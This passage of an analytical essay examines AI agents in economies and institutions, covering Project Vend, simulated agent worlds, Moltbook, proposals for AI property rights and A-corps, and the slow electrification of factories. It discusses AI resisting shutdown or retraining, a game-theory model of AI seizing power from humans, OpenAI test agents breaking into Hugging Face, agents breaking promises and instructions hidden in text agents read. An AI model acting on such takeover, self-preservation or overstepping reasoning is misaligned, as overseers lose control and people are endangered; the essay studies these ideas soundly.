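How serious this becomes depends on whether extra computing power keeps improving an agent's results. Shahidi and colleagues think the gains will eventually level off, in which case almost everyone could afford a good negotiator. Companies might then give agents away and earn money from advertising or from steering purchases. Shahidi and colleagues use the term "bowling-shoe" agent for one that a platform lends to its customers for free. Such an agent may favour the platform.

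People with equally good agents would still differ in wealth. Krier concedes that a poor farmer might accept a low price for the right to pollute his land because he needs cash now. Medema's extra condition excludes this case. In such cases, the amount of pollution depends on who holds the rights at first, and the "efficient" result partly reflects who had money to begin with.

### Shops and small economies run by agents

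In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The experiment, called Project Vend, lost money. Claude let employees talk it into discounts, sold metal cubes for less than they had cost, and passed up an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15 online. In a second phase later that year, with newer models and better tools, the shop largely stopped losing money. Part of the improvement came from making Claude follow procedures that human businesses also use, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price.

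Microsoft researchers simulated a whole market in 2025, with an AI agent representing each of 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, which made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable as a better product. They mostly didn't compare everything on sale, even though doing so would have taken little effort. Both experiments used models that companies have since replaced with much more capable ones, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of what agents can do now.

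In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave agents much less direction. They put six identical agents into each of 24 simulated worlds. Half the worlds used GPT models and half used DeepSeek. Each agent started with 38 units of energy, used 3 units a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and dropped out when it ran out. Each day there were three hacking puzzles that agents could solve for 14, 22 and 34 units. The agents could send messages, transfer energy, run for office and vote, but their instructions contained no strategy for trading, lending or cooperating.

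In one additional world without paid work, the agents exchanged 83 messages and chose leaders but never transferred energy. In the first 12 worlds with work, they made 86 transfers. Thirty-four went to agents that could not otherwise have covered the next day's energy charge, and 30 of those recipients survived it. The agents also made 18 loans. Zhang and Shang counted a loan only if messages mentioned a debt and energy flowed back within a day. Altogether the transfers moved about 135 units, less than 4 percent of what the agents started with or earned, so the agents lived mostly on their own energy.

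Zhang and Shang also tested whether political power mattered. In six of the 12 worlds, the winner of each election decided who got the puzzles. In the other six, the winner had only a title, and the software assigned the puzzles at random. They measured inequality on a scale from 0 to 1, averaging inequality in puzzles received and energy held. It was 0.085 higher when the winner had real power, mostly because of differences in energy. Winners with real power also gave themselves more of the work. But their worlds had about 2.7 fewer days on which work went unassigned, and the longest period that any agent went without work was 1.5 days shorter. A self-interested leader was apparently better than no leader, although with only 12 worlds the result just met the statistical threshold they had set in advance.

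In four other worlds, agents that ran out of energy could carry on. There was one transfer in these worlds, compared with 41 in the matching worlds where energy mattered. Candidates for office, however, made 36 promises of work and kept nine. Zhang and Shang conclude that the agents' politics had shifted from survival to control of scarce work. Their breakdown by model makes this less convincing, because nearly all of the fall in transfers came from the two GPT worlds and all of the increase in promises came from the two DeepSeek worlds. The results may reflect how these particular models behave more than how agents behave in general.

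Some of the behaviour looked very human. In one world, a candidate promised another agent a puzzle in exchange for its support, won the election and gave the puzzles to others. It later wrote, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Language models are trained on many accounts of loans and broken campaign promises, so the agents may not have invented such behaviour. The researchers had also supplied the currency, the office and the elections, and no agent could amend the election rules. The agents worked within these institutions, developing informal practices under a fixed constitution, so the experiment could not have detected a change in how the constitution itself evolves.

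### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that launched in January 2026, was a less controlled test. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) studied its first twelve days through 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments. The agents most often ran on OpenClaw, a free program that stores an agent's character and memories in editable text files and runs the agent on a schedule.

It is hard to tell how much of this people directed. Lewis examined three agents whose activity carried machine signatures that rule out a person operating them by hand, but three selected cases can't show how common this was among all the accounts. People may still have directed these three agents, because an owner can edit the file that describes an agent's character, which is stored on the owner's computer or a rented machine. An owner who writes "you love arguing about philosophy" in that file may get hundreds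 of philosophical posts without typing any of them. Outsiders can also interfere by hiding instructions in text that the agent will read.

The agents that Lewis studied wrote a lot about their own memory, which they must keep compressing to leave room for other work. One post was titled "Every summary is a funeral". They also found practical uses for ideas from human culture. Muslim scholars have traditionally judged a hadith, a report of what the prophet Muhammad said or did, partly by the chain of people who passed it on. Agents on Moltbook adapted this idea to decide whether to trust a "skill" (a downloadable add-on) and to judge whether somebody had tampered with their memories.

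An idea that agents copied can still be an institution. People often copy institutions, as Spain did when it took its bureaucracy to America. But in North's sense an institution also needs enforcement. The agents would have an institution if those across the network routinely refused skills without a proper chain and shunned any agent that spread them. Lewis's three case studies are evidence that agents can adapt a human rule to a new purpose, which is an earlier step.

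Lewis also describes how Wikipedia, an established institution, dealt with an agent called Tom that had written articles for it. The site's editors asked whether there was a person behind the account, and blocked it. A March 2026 post on Tom's blog objected that "Wikipedia's policies assume a person" and called the policy on bots misguided. The editors applied their rule in the usual way, though the criticism may be fair. The block kept Tom from replying on the page where they had questioned it.

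### Institutions designed for agents

Some researchers want to design institutions for AI agents rather than wait to see what the agents develop. Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the term "virtual agent economy" for a layer of the economy in which, as Krier puts it, agents deal with one another at speeds and scales beyond direct human oversight. According to Bryan, Tomašev's group expects such an economy to emerge without a plan and to be permeable, meaning that events in it affect the human economy. An agent in Zhang and Shang's worlds could go bankrupt without hurting anybody outside the simulation, but if a company's purchasing agent spends its whole budget on the wrong parts, people may lose their jobs. Tomašev and colleagues have also suggested that general intelligence might first appear in a network of specialised agents that trade skills, with no single system able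 to do everything. If so, testing systems one at a time could miss it.

Agents currently lack some basic institutions. Hadfield and Koh point out that a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, and that credit ratings would be impossible without legal identities. Agents have no comparable register. Such a register could tie each agent to a person or company responsible for its actions, but courts rarely hold people liable for actions they could neither foresee nor control. The alternative is to give agents their own legal status.

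Agents could also make some agreements that people can't, because people can't inspect each other's intentions. In theory, two agents that can read each other's code can each adopt the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one". Neither can then gain by changing its program to cheat, because the programs would no longer match and the other agent wouldn't cooperate. This holds even if they meet only once and no court would enforce the agreement. In practice, a language model's code reveals little about what it will do, so the idea suits simple programs better than the agents companies now sell.

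In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through interactions among billions of people and even more AI agents. They call the idea of a single godlike machine "almost certainly wrong". They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from language, writing and bureaucracy rather than better individual brains. They also point to models such as DeepSeek-R1, which reason more accurately when their internal text resembles a debate among several points of view.

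Developers usually align a model by having people rate its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child, doubt that it can work for billions of agents, and propose "institutional alignment" instead. A court functions because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are well defined, whoever fills them. AI agents could have defined roles too. For example, a labour department's AI could audit a company's hiring software, and a court's AI could check the government's own systems.

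This has two difficulties. First, human courts also rely on the judge and the attorneys being different people. If one company's model fills all three roles, a single flaw may mislead them all, and their agreement will prove little. Second, an intelligence made up of many agents can still have a single owner. Bostrom's AI runs as thousands of copies, and a company could operate a city of agents with one set of goals. Evans and colleagues want power to check power, but that requires separate owners as well as many agents.

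Some evidence suggests that the way AI agents are organised affects how many tasks they complete. Fei, Guo and Xiao (2026), in *When Agents Evolve, Institutions Follow*, turned seven historical governments into workflows for AI agents and gave each the same tasks. For example, their version of Tang China has a planner, a reviewer who can send plans back, and six ministries that work in parallel. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of these workflows and a single agent working alone completed with each of three models.

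| Arrangement | MiniMax M2.5 | Kimi K2.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 31.1 | 21.7 | 63.8 |
| Tang China (one review stage) | 88.2 | 21.6 | 27.2 |
| Mongol Empire (chain of command) | 59.3 | 67.3 | 46.3 |
| Edo Japan (independent domains) | 83.7 | 12.3 | 87.7 |
| United States (five review stages) | 43.0 | 13.0 | 51.1 |

The Tang arrangement was the best for MiniMax and the worst for Gemini, so a designer can't just copy whichever government did well in one test. With Kimi, a single agent beat most of the governments. The comparison with history is also loose, because real governments must deal with people who want different things, while these agents all worked on the same task. Fei and colleagues tested ways of dividing up work, which is only part of what an institution does.

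Törnberg proposes to fill this gap with experiments in which matched groups of agents live under different rules. This is close to running a country twice with the same citizens, which researchers can't do. Under one rule he would test, an agent's operator must earn credits by reviewing other agents' papers before submitting the agent's own. This might lead to careful reviews, or to superficial ones and deals between operators to approve each other's work. He also wants to measure how much a group achieves separately from whether it keeps to the goals people set for it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face would have scored well on achievement but badly on keeping to those goals.

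Törnberg has built MoltJournal, a scientific journal for AI agents, to illustrate the approach, but reports no results from it yet. Its constitution is a machine-readable file with a record of every version. He insists that people must keep authority over what groups of agents are for and which risks are acceptable, and that those people must answer to everyone affected. He concedes that experiments can test whether agents obey a goal but not whether the goal is legitimate.

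## A proposal to give AI systems property, contracts and legal liability

A person who owns a house and a business has reasons to obey the law even if she dislikes much of it, because she could lose what she owns and relies on the courts to protect it. An AI agent has no such reasons, because it owns nothing and its owner can delete it. If AI systems gained from property and trade, they might have reason to uphold the institutions that make both possible. This is the strongest argument that very capable AI could stay within existing institutions, and it doesn't require anyone to give AI good values.

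### Hanson on law and values

Robin Hanson, who disputed Yudkowsky's idea of a lone leader, made an early version of the argument in *Prefer Law to Values* (2009). He compared living among far more capable robots to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees don't expect to earn much from their skills, so they mostly care whether the locals respect their property. He argued that if robots used the same law with people as among themselves, people could live comfortably on their savings "in whatever weird world they conjure" (quoted in Foresight Institute's *Prefer Law To Values*).

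In another post, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson pointed out that people have long used trade, contracts, law and treaties to keep the peace with strangers. These methods can work between strangers who don't share values, as long as they are similar enough to use them.

A reader replied to Hanson that engineers who can make robots value obedience can give them other good values too. *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, a post on LessWrong, adds that an AI that wanted what was good for you would be far better than one that merely traded with you. Both points are right if developers can choose an AI's values and check the result. If they can't, Hanson's approach is more useful, but it needs an explanation of why robots wouldn't rob retirees.

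### The game without contracts

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) uses game theory to study conflict between people and AI systems that have somewhat different goals from people, plan ahead, and are roughly as capable as humans. The law now treats such a system as its developer's property. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or retrain it, and the police will side with the company. The AI therefore has a reason to resist, which gives people a reason to act first.

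In the game, humans attack by permanently stopping the AI from pursuing its goals, and the AI attacks by permanently taking power from humans. The payoffs are illustrative, with the AI's listed first.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing otherwise. If they don't, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 otherwise. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. The result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked.

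Threatening the AI with punishment doesn't help, because it already expects people to shut it down. Salib and Goldstein also doubt that a right not to be deleted would be enough. Humans lose whatever the AI gains from such a right, so the AI has reason to suspect that they will withdraw it. The right is also fragile. In their example, it can prevent war if a one-sided attack is worth 5,000, but not if it is worth 3,999.

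### The game with contracts

Suppose an AI offers to design a vaccine in return for computing time. Without a court to enforce the deal, either side could take what it wanted and give nothing back, so neither would bother to bargain. Salib and Goldstein propose letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as corporations already can. Property rights would stop others from confiscating what an AI earns. If an AI could not sue, people could force it into a deal by threatening to damage it.

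A contract not to attack would be worthless, since a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. But courts can enforce small deals, and the parties can keep making them. In the game, each deal is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 deals each side has earned more than 5,000, which is more than it could get from a successful attack.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
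| **AI trades** | 0 / 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

With contracts, each side does best by trading if the other trades, but it still does best by attacking if the other attacks. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that contracts add a peaceful equilibrium without removing the violent one, so each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. If all future trade is worth 6,000 to the AI, it should trade only if it thinks the chance that humans will trade is above 50 percent. If trade is worth 10,000, a chance of 17 percent is enough. Salib and Goldstein would grant the rights before AI is dangerous, as a sacrifice that signals that people intend to trade.

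The result also depends on how patient the AI is. Trade is worth more than attacking only if the AI discounts each successive deal by less than 0.06 percent, which at one deal a day is about 20 percent a year. If each deal counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, less than an attack. Salib and Goldstein are therefore too optimistic when they write that counting later gains for less would generally just mean that more deals were needed. A patient AI would easily stay below the 0.06 percent limit, but one that expects its developer to replace it within months might not, unless it cares about what happens afterwards. The game must also have no known end, because near a known last date too little trade would remain to outweigh an attack.

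There is some evidence that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who could trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But trade does not guarantee peace. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other before they went to war in 1914.

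### Comparative advantage without a living wage

Salib and Goldstein think people may still have something to offer in trade with AI, even if AI becomes better at every task. Their example is a tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges $300. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. The accountant has a comparative advantage, meaning that she gives up less by doing the work than the lawyer would.

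An AI can copy itself, so it is unlikely to run short of time, but it may run short of chips. It would then gain by paying people to maintain its servers, which would free its chips for more valuable work. Paying people can remain worthwhile however capable the AI becomes, as long as they don't use up the resource it is short of. If that resource is energy, which people also need, Salib and Goldstein concede that the AI's incentive would be to seize the power supply and "let humans starve in the dark".

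Comparative advantage also doesn't guarantee a living wage. Suppose a person needs $30 a day to live, and an AI could do the same day's work using computing time worth $50. The AI would pay up to $50 for the person's work. If better robots let it do the work with $5 of computing time, it would pay at most $5. Both sides would still gain from the trade, but the worker couldn't live on the wage. The maximum wage is the amount of computing time needed to replace a day's work multiplied by the value of that time. Better AI reduces the amount needed but may raise its value, so the maximum wage could rise or fall. Salib and Goldstein expect that people could become very rich, but say this is not guaranteed.

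Hanson's retirees live on property, so they could prosper even if wages collapsed, but people without savings would depend on taxes and benefits. A collapse in wages would also weaken the case for peace. Salib and Goldstein accept that if human labour became worthless, AI systems would have no reason to keep trading with people once they had bought the resources they wanted. People's safety would then depend on Hanson's hope that robots wouldn't undermine laws they also used among themselves.

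A case that Salib and Goldstein mention in a footnote bears on that hope. In early modern Portugal, the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it accused of secretly practising Judaism. As Hanson's argument requires, this also hurt other people's trade, because lenders couldn't recover money from imprisoned merchants and foreigners became reluctant to do business. But the king and the nobles could do little to stop the confiscations.

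### When breaking the law pays

The law won't restrain an AI that would do better by breaking it. Salib and Goldstein accept that rights wouldn't restrain an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no risk or loss and had nothing to gain from trade. In that case, they write, "We are dead either way." They expect rights to help with AI systems that are hard to control but would still risk a lot in a conflict, and they think this describes a wide range of systems.

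Peace within that range could still become very unequal. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20 percent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can expect 40 percent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful split that gives them more. If the AI instead had a 95 percent chance of winning and the war would destroy only 2 percent, it could expect about 93 percent from fighting, so a peaceful split would have to give it at least that much. People might keep the peace by accepting worse and worse terms, without any attack or broken contract.

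Rights could also help an AI to reach that position, since it could spend its earnings on computing power or weapons. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. They would forbid an AI to buy political influence or to improve itself without human oversight, and would require it to record how it used its computing power. An AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaching these duties. The fine would depend on how much the breach helped the AI to escape control, even if it had done no harm yet. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems a right to privacy or to copy themselves freely.

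### The A-corp

A court has to identify an AI before it can fine it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) illustrates the problem with a story set in 2030. A man lets Claude improve his slow internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a GPT model and sends several small Qwen agents to survey nearby networks. Three months later the FBI visits the man because his home has been using a defence contractor's network. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody can trace the version of Claude that approved the connection.

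A court in this case would need to identify the people behind the agents, which Arbel and colleagues call "thin" identity. They argue that courts also need "thick" identity, a way to tell the agents themselves apart, so that a penalty falls on the ones that misbehaved. Owners can't supervise every decision an agent makes, just as a supermarket can't prevent every crime by its staff.

The proposed solution is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that people own and AI systems run. It can own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A public register lists its human owners. One or more AI managers hold a secret digital key that lets them act for the company, and they can issue limited permissions to other agents. Whatever an agent does with the company's credentials counts as the company's act.

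Suppose the man in the story had put $2,000 into an A-corp. Claude would hold the main key. One copy of Claude could inspect his settings but not change them, another could spend up to $100, and the Qwen agents could only look at nearby routers and take notes. Each approval would carry a digital signature, so investigators could trace it to the A-corp and then to him. If the contractor won $1,500 in damages, the A-corp would pay.

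If the damages were $50,000, the A-corp could pay only $2,000, leaving the contractor $48,000 short. The A-corp's owner would normally lose only his stake, as a shareholder does. A court could make him pay more if he had given the company too little money for its risks, mixed its money with his own, used it for fraud or ordered the wrongdoing. A developer who negligently built a harmful system could also be liable. Arbel and colleagues would consider unlimited liability if these rules proved too weak.

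The signatures are also of limited use in this story. A router with a default password lets in anyone who types it, with or without an A-corp's credentials. An agent that exceeded its instructions could leave its signature out, much as OpenAI's test agents used a channel that nobody had authorised. Arbel and colleagues expect deception and want the law to require registration and penalise businesses that deal with unregistered agents. That would make it harder for such an agent to buy computing power, but it wouldn't identify one that had already broken in.

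Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to solve the problem of thick identity without anyone having to define an individual AI. Every agent needs computing power, which costs money, so an AI manager has good reason to share its key only with agents that have the same goals. A-corps that choose these agents badly will waste their money and fail. Those that survive should each act like a single agent that responds to fines. This is plausible, but competition would reward any profitable strategy, including undetected crime.

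An A-corp also gives AI less of a stake than Salib and Goldstein's game requires. Its owners can take the profits or close the company. Arbel and colleagues suggest that a sensible owner might let the AI spend some of the money on its own goals, as a kind of salary. But the AI would have no right to that money.

### The law in late 2026

US law treats AI systems as property, and lawmakers continue to put duties on the people and companies behind them. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a law signed in October lets the state sue developers whose companion chatbots behave in prohibited ways with children. The penalties can include shutting down the chatbot. *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes bills with duties for employers, platforms, developers and others. One would stop employers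 from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers.

Idaho ruled out personhood for AI in 2022 and Utah did so in 2024, in laws that also cover animals and parts of nature. The European Parliament instead suggested a status of "electronic persons" for some robots in 2017, but its resolution had no legal force. Wyoming and Tennessee recognise companies that make decisions through an algorithm, and Arbel and colleagues see A-corps as a modest step from these. In both states the legal person is the company, not the software. An A-corp might get around a ban on AI personhood in the same way, although Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, requires a corporation's directors to be human.

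A Canadian case shows why companies might welcome A-corps. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer its chatbot had misinformed about a discount. The airline had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument, but an A-corp would make a version of it legally credible.

### Influence without a vote

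Suppose that A-corps obey every law and within twenty years own a third of the country's businesses. Like other companies, they hire lobbyists, sponsor research and threaten to move when a city plans a new tax. On North's account, they now have the bargaining power to shape new laws. A legislature could therefore create A-corps through an ordinary change in the law and still change who influences later laws.

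Arbel and colleagues reply that without A-corps, the profits from automation might go to a few AI companies instead. People would keep the vote, so they could tax A-corps and share out the money, ban them from critical sectors, or let them grow only once they had a record of good behaviour. Taxes might even do less economic damage than they do now, because an AI is unlikely to respond to them by choosing leisure over work.

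These are real powers, but they depend on voters being able to use them against wealthy opponents. Salib and Goldstein's proposed ban on buying political influence would help, though an A-corp's human owners could still spend their dividends on politics. The US Supreme Court has also protected corporate spending on elections since 2010, so A-corps could challenge the ban in court.

Salib and Goldstein themselves give a reason to doubt that the vote is enough. They suggest that AI systems could be secure without the vote, because foreign companies can't vote either and governments rarely tax them into ruin, since that would lose them the benefits of trade. The more a country relied on A-corps for its income, the more reason its government would have to hold back, whatever the voters wanted.

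## Factory electrification and the claim that institutions set the pace

An A-corp cannot own anything until a legislature passes a statute, an agency builds a register and courts work out how to treat digital signatures. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect delays like these to slow most important uses of AI, however capable it becomes. Their main precedent is the electric motor, which American factories took about forty years to use well.

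### Electric motors in buildings made for steam

A steam-powered factory usually had one big engine that turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to the machines. Owners stacked the machines on several floors to keep them close to the engine, in buildings strong enough to carry the shafts.

Thomas Edison introduced central power stations in 1881, and the economic historian Paul David traced how slowly factories then adopted electricity. The earlier figures in the table come from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and the last two come from David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003).

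| Year | Electricity's share of the power driving machines in US factories |
|---|---|
| About 1890 | well under 0.5% |
| 1899 | about 5% |
| 1904 | about 11% |
| 1919 | just over 50% |
| 1929 | nearly 80% |

Devine (1983) gives almost the same figure for 1929, 78 percent, and notes that a factory had first used an electric motor only 45 years earlier. The change was fast and complete by the standards of energy history.

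Productivity growth took longer to pick up. For about three decades, manufacturing output grew less than 1 percent a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew more than 5 percent a year faster. Productivity growth rose in 13 of the 14 major groups of industries. The exception was transport equipment, where it had already been unusually fast in the previous decade. Because nearly every group improved at once, a common cause is more likely than a series of separate inventions.

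One cause was a change in how factories used their motors. An owner with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap it, so many first adopted "group drive", in which an electric motor turned a section of the old shafting. The building, belts and order of the machines stayed the same. The large gains came with "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could build light, single-storey factories and arrange machines in the order of the work. They could also change one department without stopping the whole plant. Narayanan and Kapoor add that workers gained more autonomy and firms had to hire and train people differently.

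Electricity also had to become cheap. By David's figures, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920.

There is an arithmetical reason for the delay as well. Let s be the share of output that firms make with a new method, and c the fraction by which it cuts unit costs. Then

productivity growth = c × (yearly rise in s) ÷ (1 − cs)

Adoption usually follows an S-curve, rising fastest in the middle. Suppose that a new method cuts costs by 30 percent and that s, the share of output using it, rises each year by 0.2 × s × (1 − s). When s is 5 percent, productivity grows by 0.3 percent a year. Growth peaks at 1.8 percent a year when s reaches 54 percent, then falls to 0.7 percent when s is 90 percent. David argues that, in general, a technology has its largest effect on growth only after it has spread to more than half of output.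 Weak productivity growth in the early years is therefore little evidence of a technology's eventual effect.

Motors explain only part of the surge. More than a million Europeans a year had moved to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war stopped this migration, and Congress restricted it by law in the early 1920s. After 1920, industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than they had been ten years earlier, which gave firms a strong reason to save labour and keep experienced staff. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of two largely separate developments, electrification and the change in the labour market. Forecasts of AI's effects based on the 1920s therefore rely on timing that depended partly on immigration law.

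The lag may also be shrinking. An essay from the IMF (2025) finds that computing raised productivity much faster than steam did in its early years, and concludes that societies have become better at using new technologies. David compared motors with computers and found that, on one measure, the two had spread at almost the same rate, about 26 percent a year. But he warned against treating such matches as more than coincidence, because the later path depends on decisions that firms and governments haven't yet made.

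### Four stages, each with its own speed limit

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They divide the path from a discovery to its full effect into four stages, which Narayanan outlined in a World Bank talk, *AI as Normal Technology*, roughly as follows.

| Stage | Example | How to measure it | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Benchmarks | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
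| Products | An AI code editor | Studies of how much it helps professionals | A system that can do a task may not do it reliably |
| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning, and concerns about safety |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalisation | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

In factories, group drive was early adoption and unit drive was adaptation.

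Self-driving cars show why AI products can be slow to develop. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but a car's software has to practise on roads, where mistakes can kill people. Developers therefore had to make testing more ambitious in small steps, which took more than two decades. Even where mistakes are less serious, much of what an organisation knows isn't written down, so an AI system has to learn it on the job, one organisation at a time.

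The distinction between the last two stages and the first two is easy to miss because a company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which Narayanan and Kapoor published in September 2025, calls such a release "deployment" and reserves "diffusion" for actual use. Figures from August 2024 are now old but still illustrate the difference: 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Personal computers had reached just 20 percent of adults after three years, though a computer cost far more than a free chatbot.

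Narayanan and Kapoor also separate capability from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. People today have much the same brains as their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the planet's climate because they have better tools and knowledge. An AI system that designs an excellent drug still can't sell it until a regulator approves it. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They want people to use measures such as audits, restricted access and automatic shut-offs to keep capable systems from gaining too much power, instead of relying on the systems to have good goals.

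According to the guide, many limits on AI's power "are (and should be) external to those systems", so an AI could not remove them by improving its own design. The phrase "and should be" makes this partly a recommendation, not only a forecast. A firm can quickly remove two external limits by giving an agent access to its passwords and bank account, and competition may give the firm a reason to do so.

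The guide's example of an institution that holds technology back is air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious and enormous costs of failing to modernise. Better software doesn't help much if nobody can coordinate its introduction.

But air traffic control is an extreme case. An airline can't switch to a rival control tower, so the system loses no customers by falling behind, and an error could kill hundreds of people. New York's taxi customers could switch, and by Hammond's figures, taxis lost most of their market to ride-sharing apps in five years. Institutions are more likely to set the pace where one body controls access and mistakes are dangerous than where newcomers can enter freely and may replace organisations that are slow to change.

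### A prediction about forecasting

Most of this will take decades to test, but Narayanan and Kapoor also made a prediction that researchers can check sooner through contests. They think that computers far surpassed people at chess because it rewards fast calculation, and that few real-world tasks are like chess. In many tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already near the limit. Their examples are persuading people to act against their own interests and forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either, especially not teams with simple software tools.

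An open contest between people and machines is a weak test of this, because the people who enter are not a trained team and luck partly decides who wins a single season. A better test would give a trained team and the best software the same questions for several seasons. If chance limits both sides, the software should at most catch up with the team and then stay about level, but if people were never near the limit, it should pull ahead.

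Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, doubts that people are near the limit. In a passage the guide quotes, he says that evolution in the African savanna put no pressure on people to get the best possible Brier score, a measure of the error in probability forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he has misread them, because human ability depends on tools, data and training as well as biology. That answers the point about the savanna, but it makes their prediction harder to test. They say that progress in AI may improve both sides of the comparison. If the human team can use the best software, it can copy the software's forecasts and never fall behind. A fair test has to specify in advance which tools the team can use, and the limit in the original wording, "simple automated tools", is reasonable.

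AI could change institutions even if its forecasts only ever match those of professionals in accuracy. Software can answer thousands of questions in a week, far more than ten professionals can. An insurer could have a forecast for every contract it signs, and a small country's foreign ministry could have as many forecasts as a large one's. In North's terms, this is a change in relative prices.

### Software that helps to reorganise the work

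AI might speed up the adaptation stage, which slowed electrification the most, because an AI agent can write new procedures, move records from one system to another, train staff and draft an application to a regulator. An electric motor couldn't draw up plans for a new factory or teach anyone to work there. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, describes a related suggestion that becoming superhuman at coding may give an AI general skills that let it advance in other fields without much feedback.

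AI companies provide the most favourable test. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, yet on METR's estimate the company's overall progress has only about doubled. A standard formula shows how both can be true. If a share p of the work becomes k times as fast and the rest stays the same, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/k)

If the staff's own work took up half of a project's time and now goes twelve times as fast, the whole project goes about 1.85 times as fast. The real share is unknown, but the formula shows why a huge gain in one activity may speed up the whole project only a little. The guide reports the same pattern in other industries, where AI often speeds up parts of the work that weren't limiting the overall pace.

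At Anthropic, however, the remaining limits are mainly chips and the time experiments take, not laws or reluctant managers. This supports the claim that limits lie outside the AI system, but not the narrower claim that those limits are institutional. The Anthropic example is also relevant to Alexander's other main disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor, which is about AI that improves itself. They think self-improvement can't remove external bottlenecks, but concede in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens.

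AI laboratories are among the easiest organisations to change, and hospitals are among the hardest. A laboratory's managers want the change, its staff understand the tools, automatic tests catch many mistakes, and nobody needs a licence to write code. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists because software would surpass them within five years. Narayanan notes that forecasters expect radiology to keep growing for decades, although no one has identified a skill that explains why hospitals still need radiologists.

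The evidence for the wider economy is mixed. In a May 2026 post, Narayanan and Kapoor cited the journalist Derek Thompson's summary that US growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. But large changes in a few occupations may not show up in national averages. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that copywriters and translators had already seen substantial job losses.

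Narayanan and Kapoor say that an attacker can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A hospital that wants AI to defend its network must buy the software, train people to use it and satisfy its lawyers, while an attacker needs only the software. Slow institutions therefore delay the benefits of AI more reliably than the damage, and can make the damage worse.

### Wheat grades and the federal government

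Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI will do away with existing institutions. In a May 2026 piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they focus less on how fast AI spreads than on who gains when it interacts with existing markets and bureaucracies. They argue that AI, markets and bureaucracies all rely on summaries that have to leave things out, and that the choice of what to leave out helps some people at the expense of others.

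One example comes from the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago. Buyers across the country wanted to order wheat without inspecting it, so merchants sorted it into a few broad grades. This made a national market possible, but it also gave an advantage to the owners of grain elevators, who bought wheat from farmers and stored it. Suppose top-grade wheat had to score 90 and sold for $1.00 a bushel, while the next grade sold for 90 cents. An elevator owner could buy one bushel that scored 94 and another that scored 86, mix them and sell both as top grade. The extra 10 cents came from quality that farmers had supplied but weren't paid for, because the grades didn't reflect it. Farmers knew they were losing money, but found it hard to organise against a system that looked purely technical.

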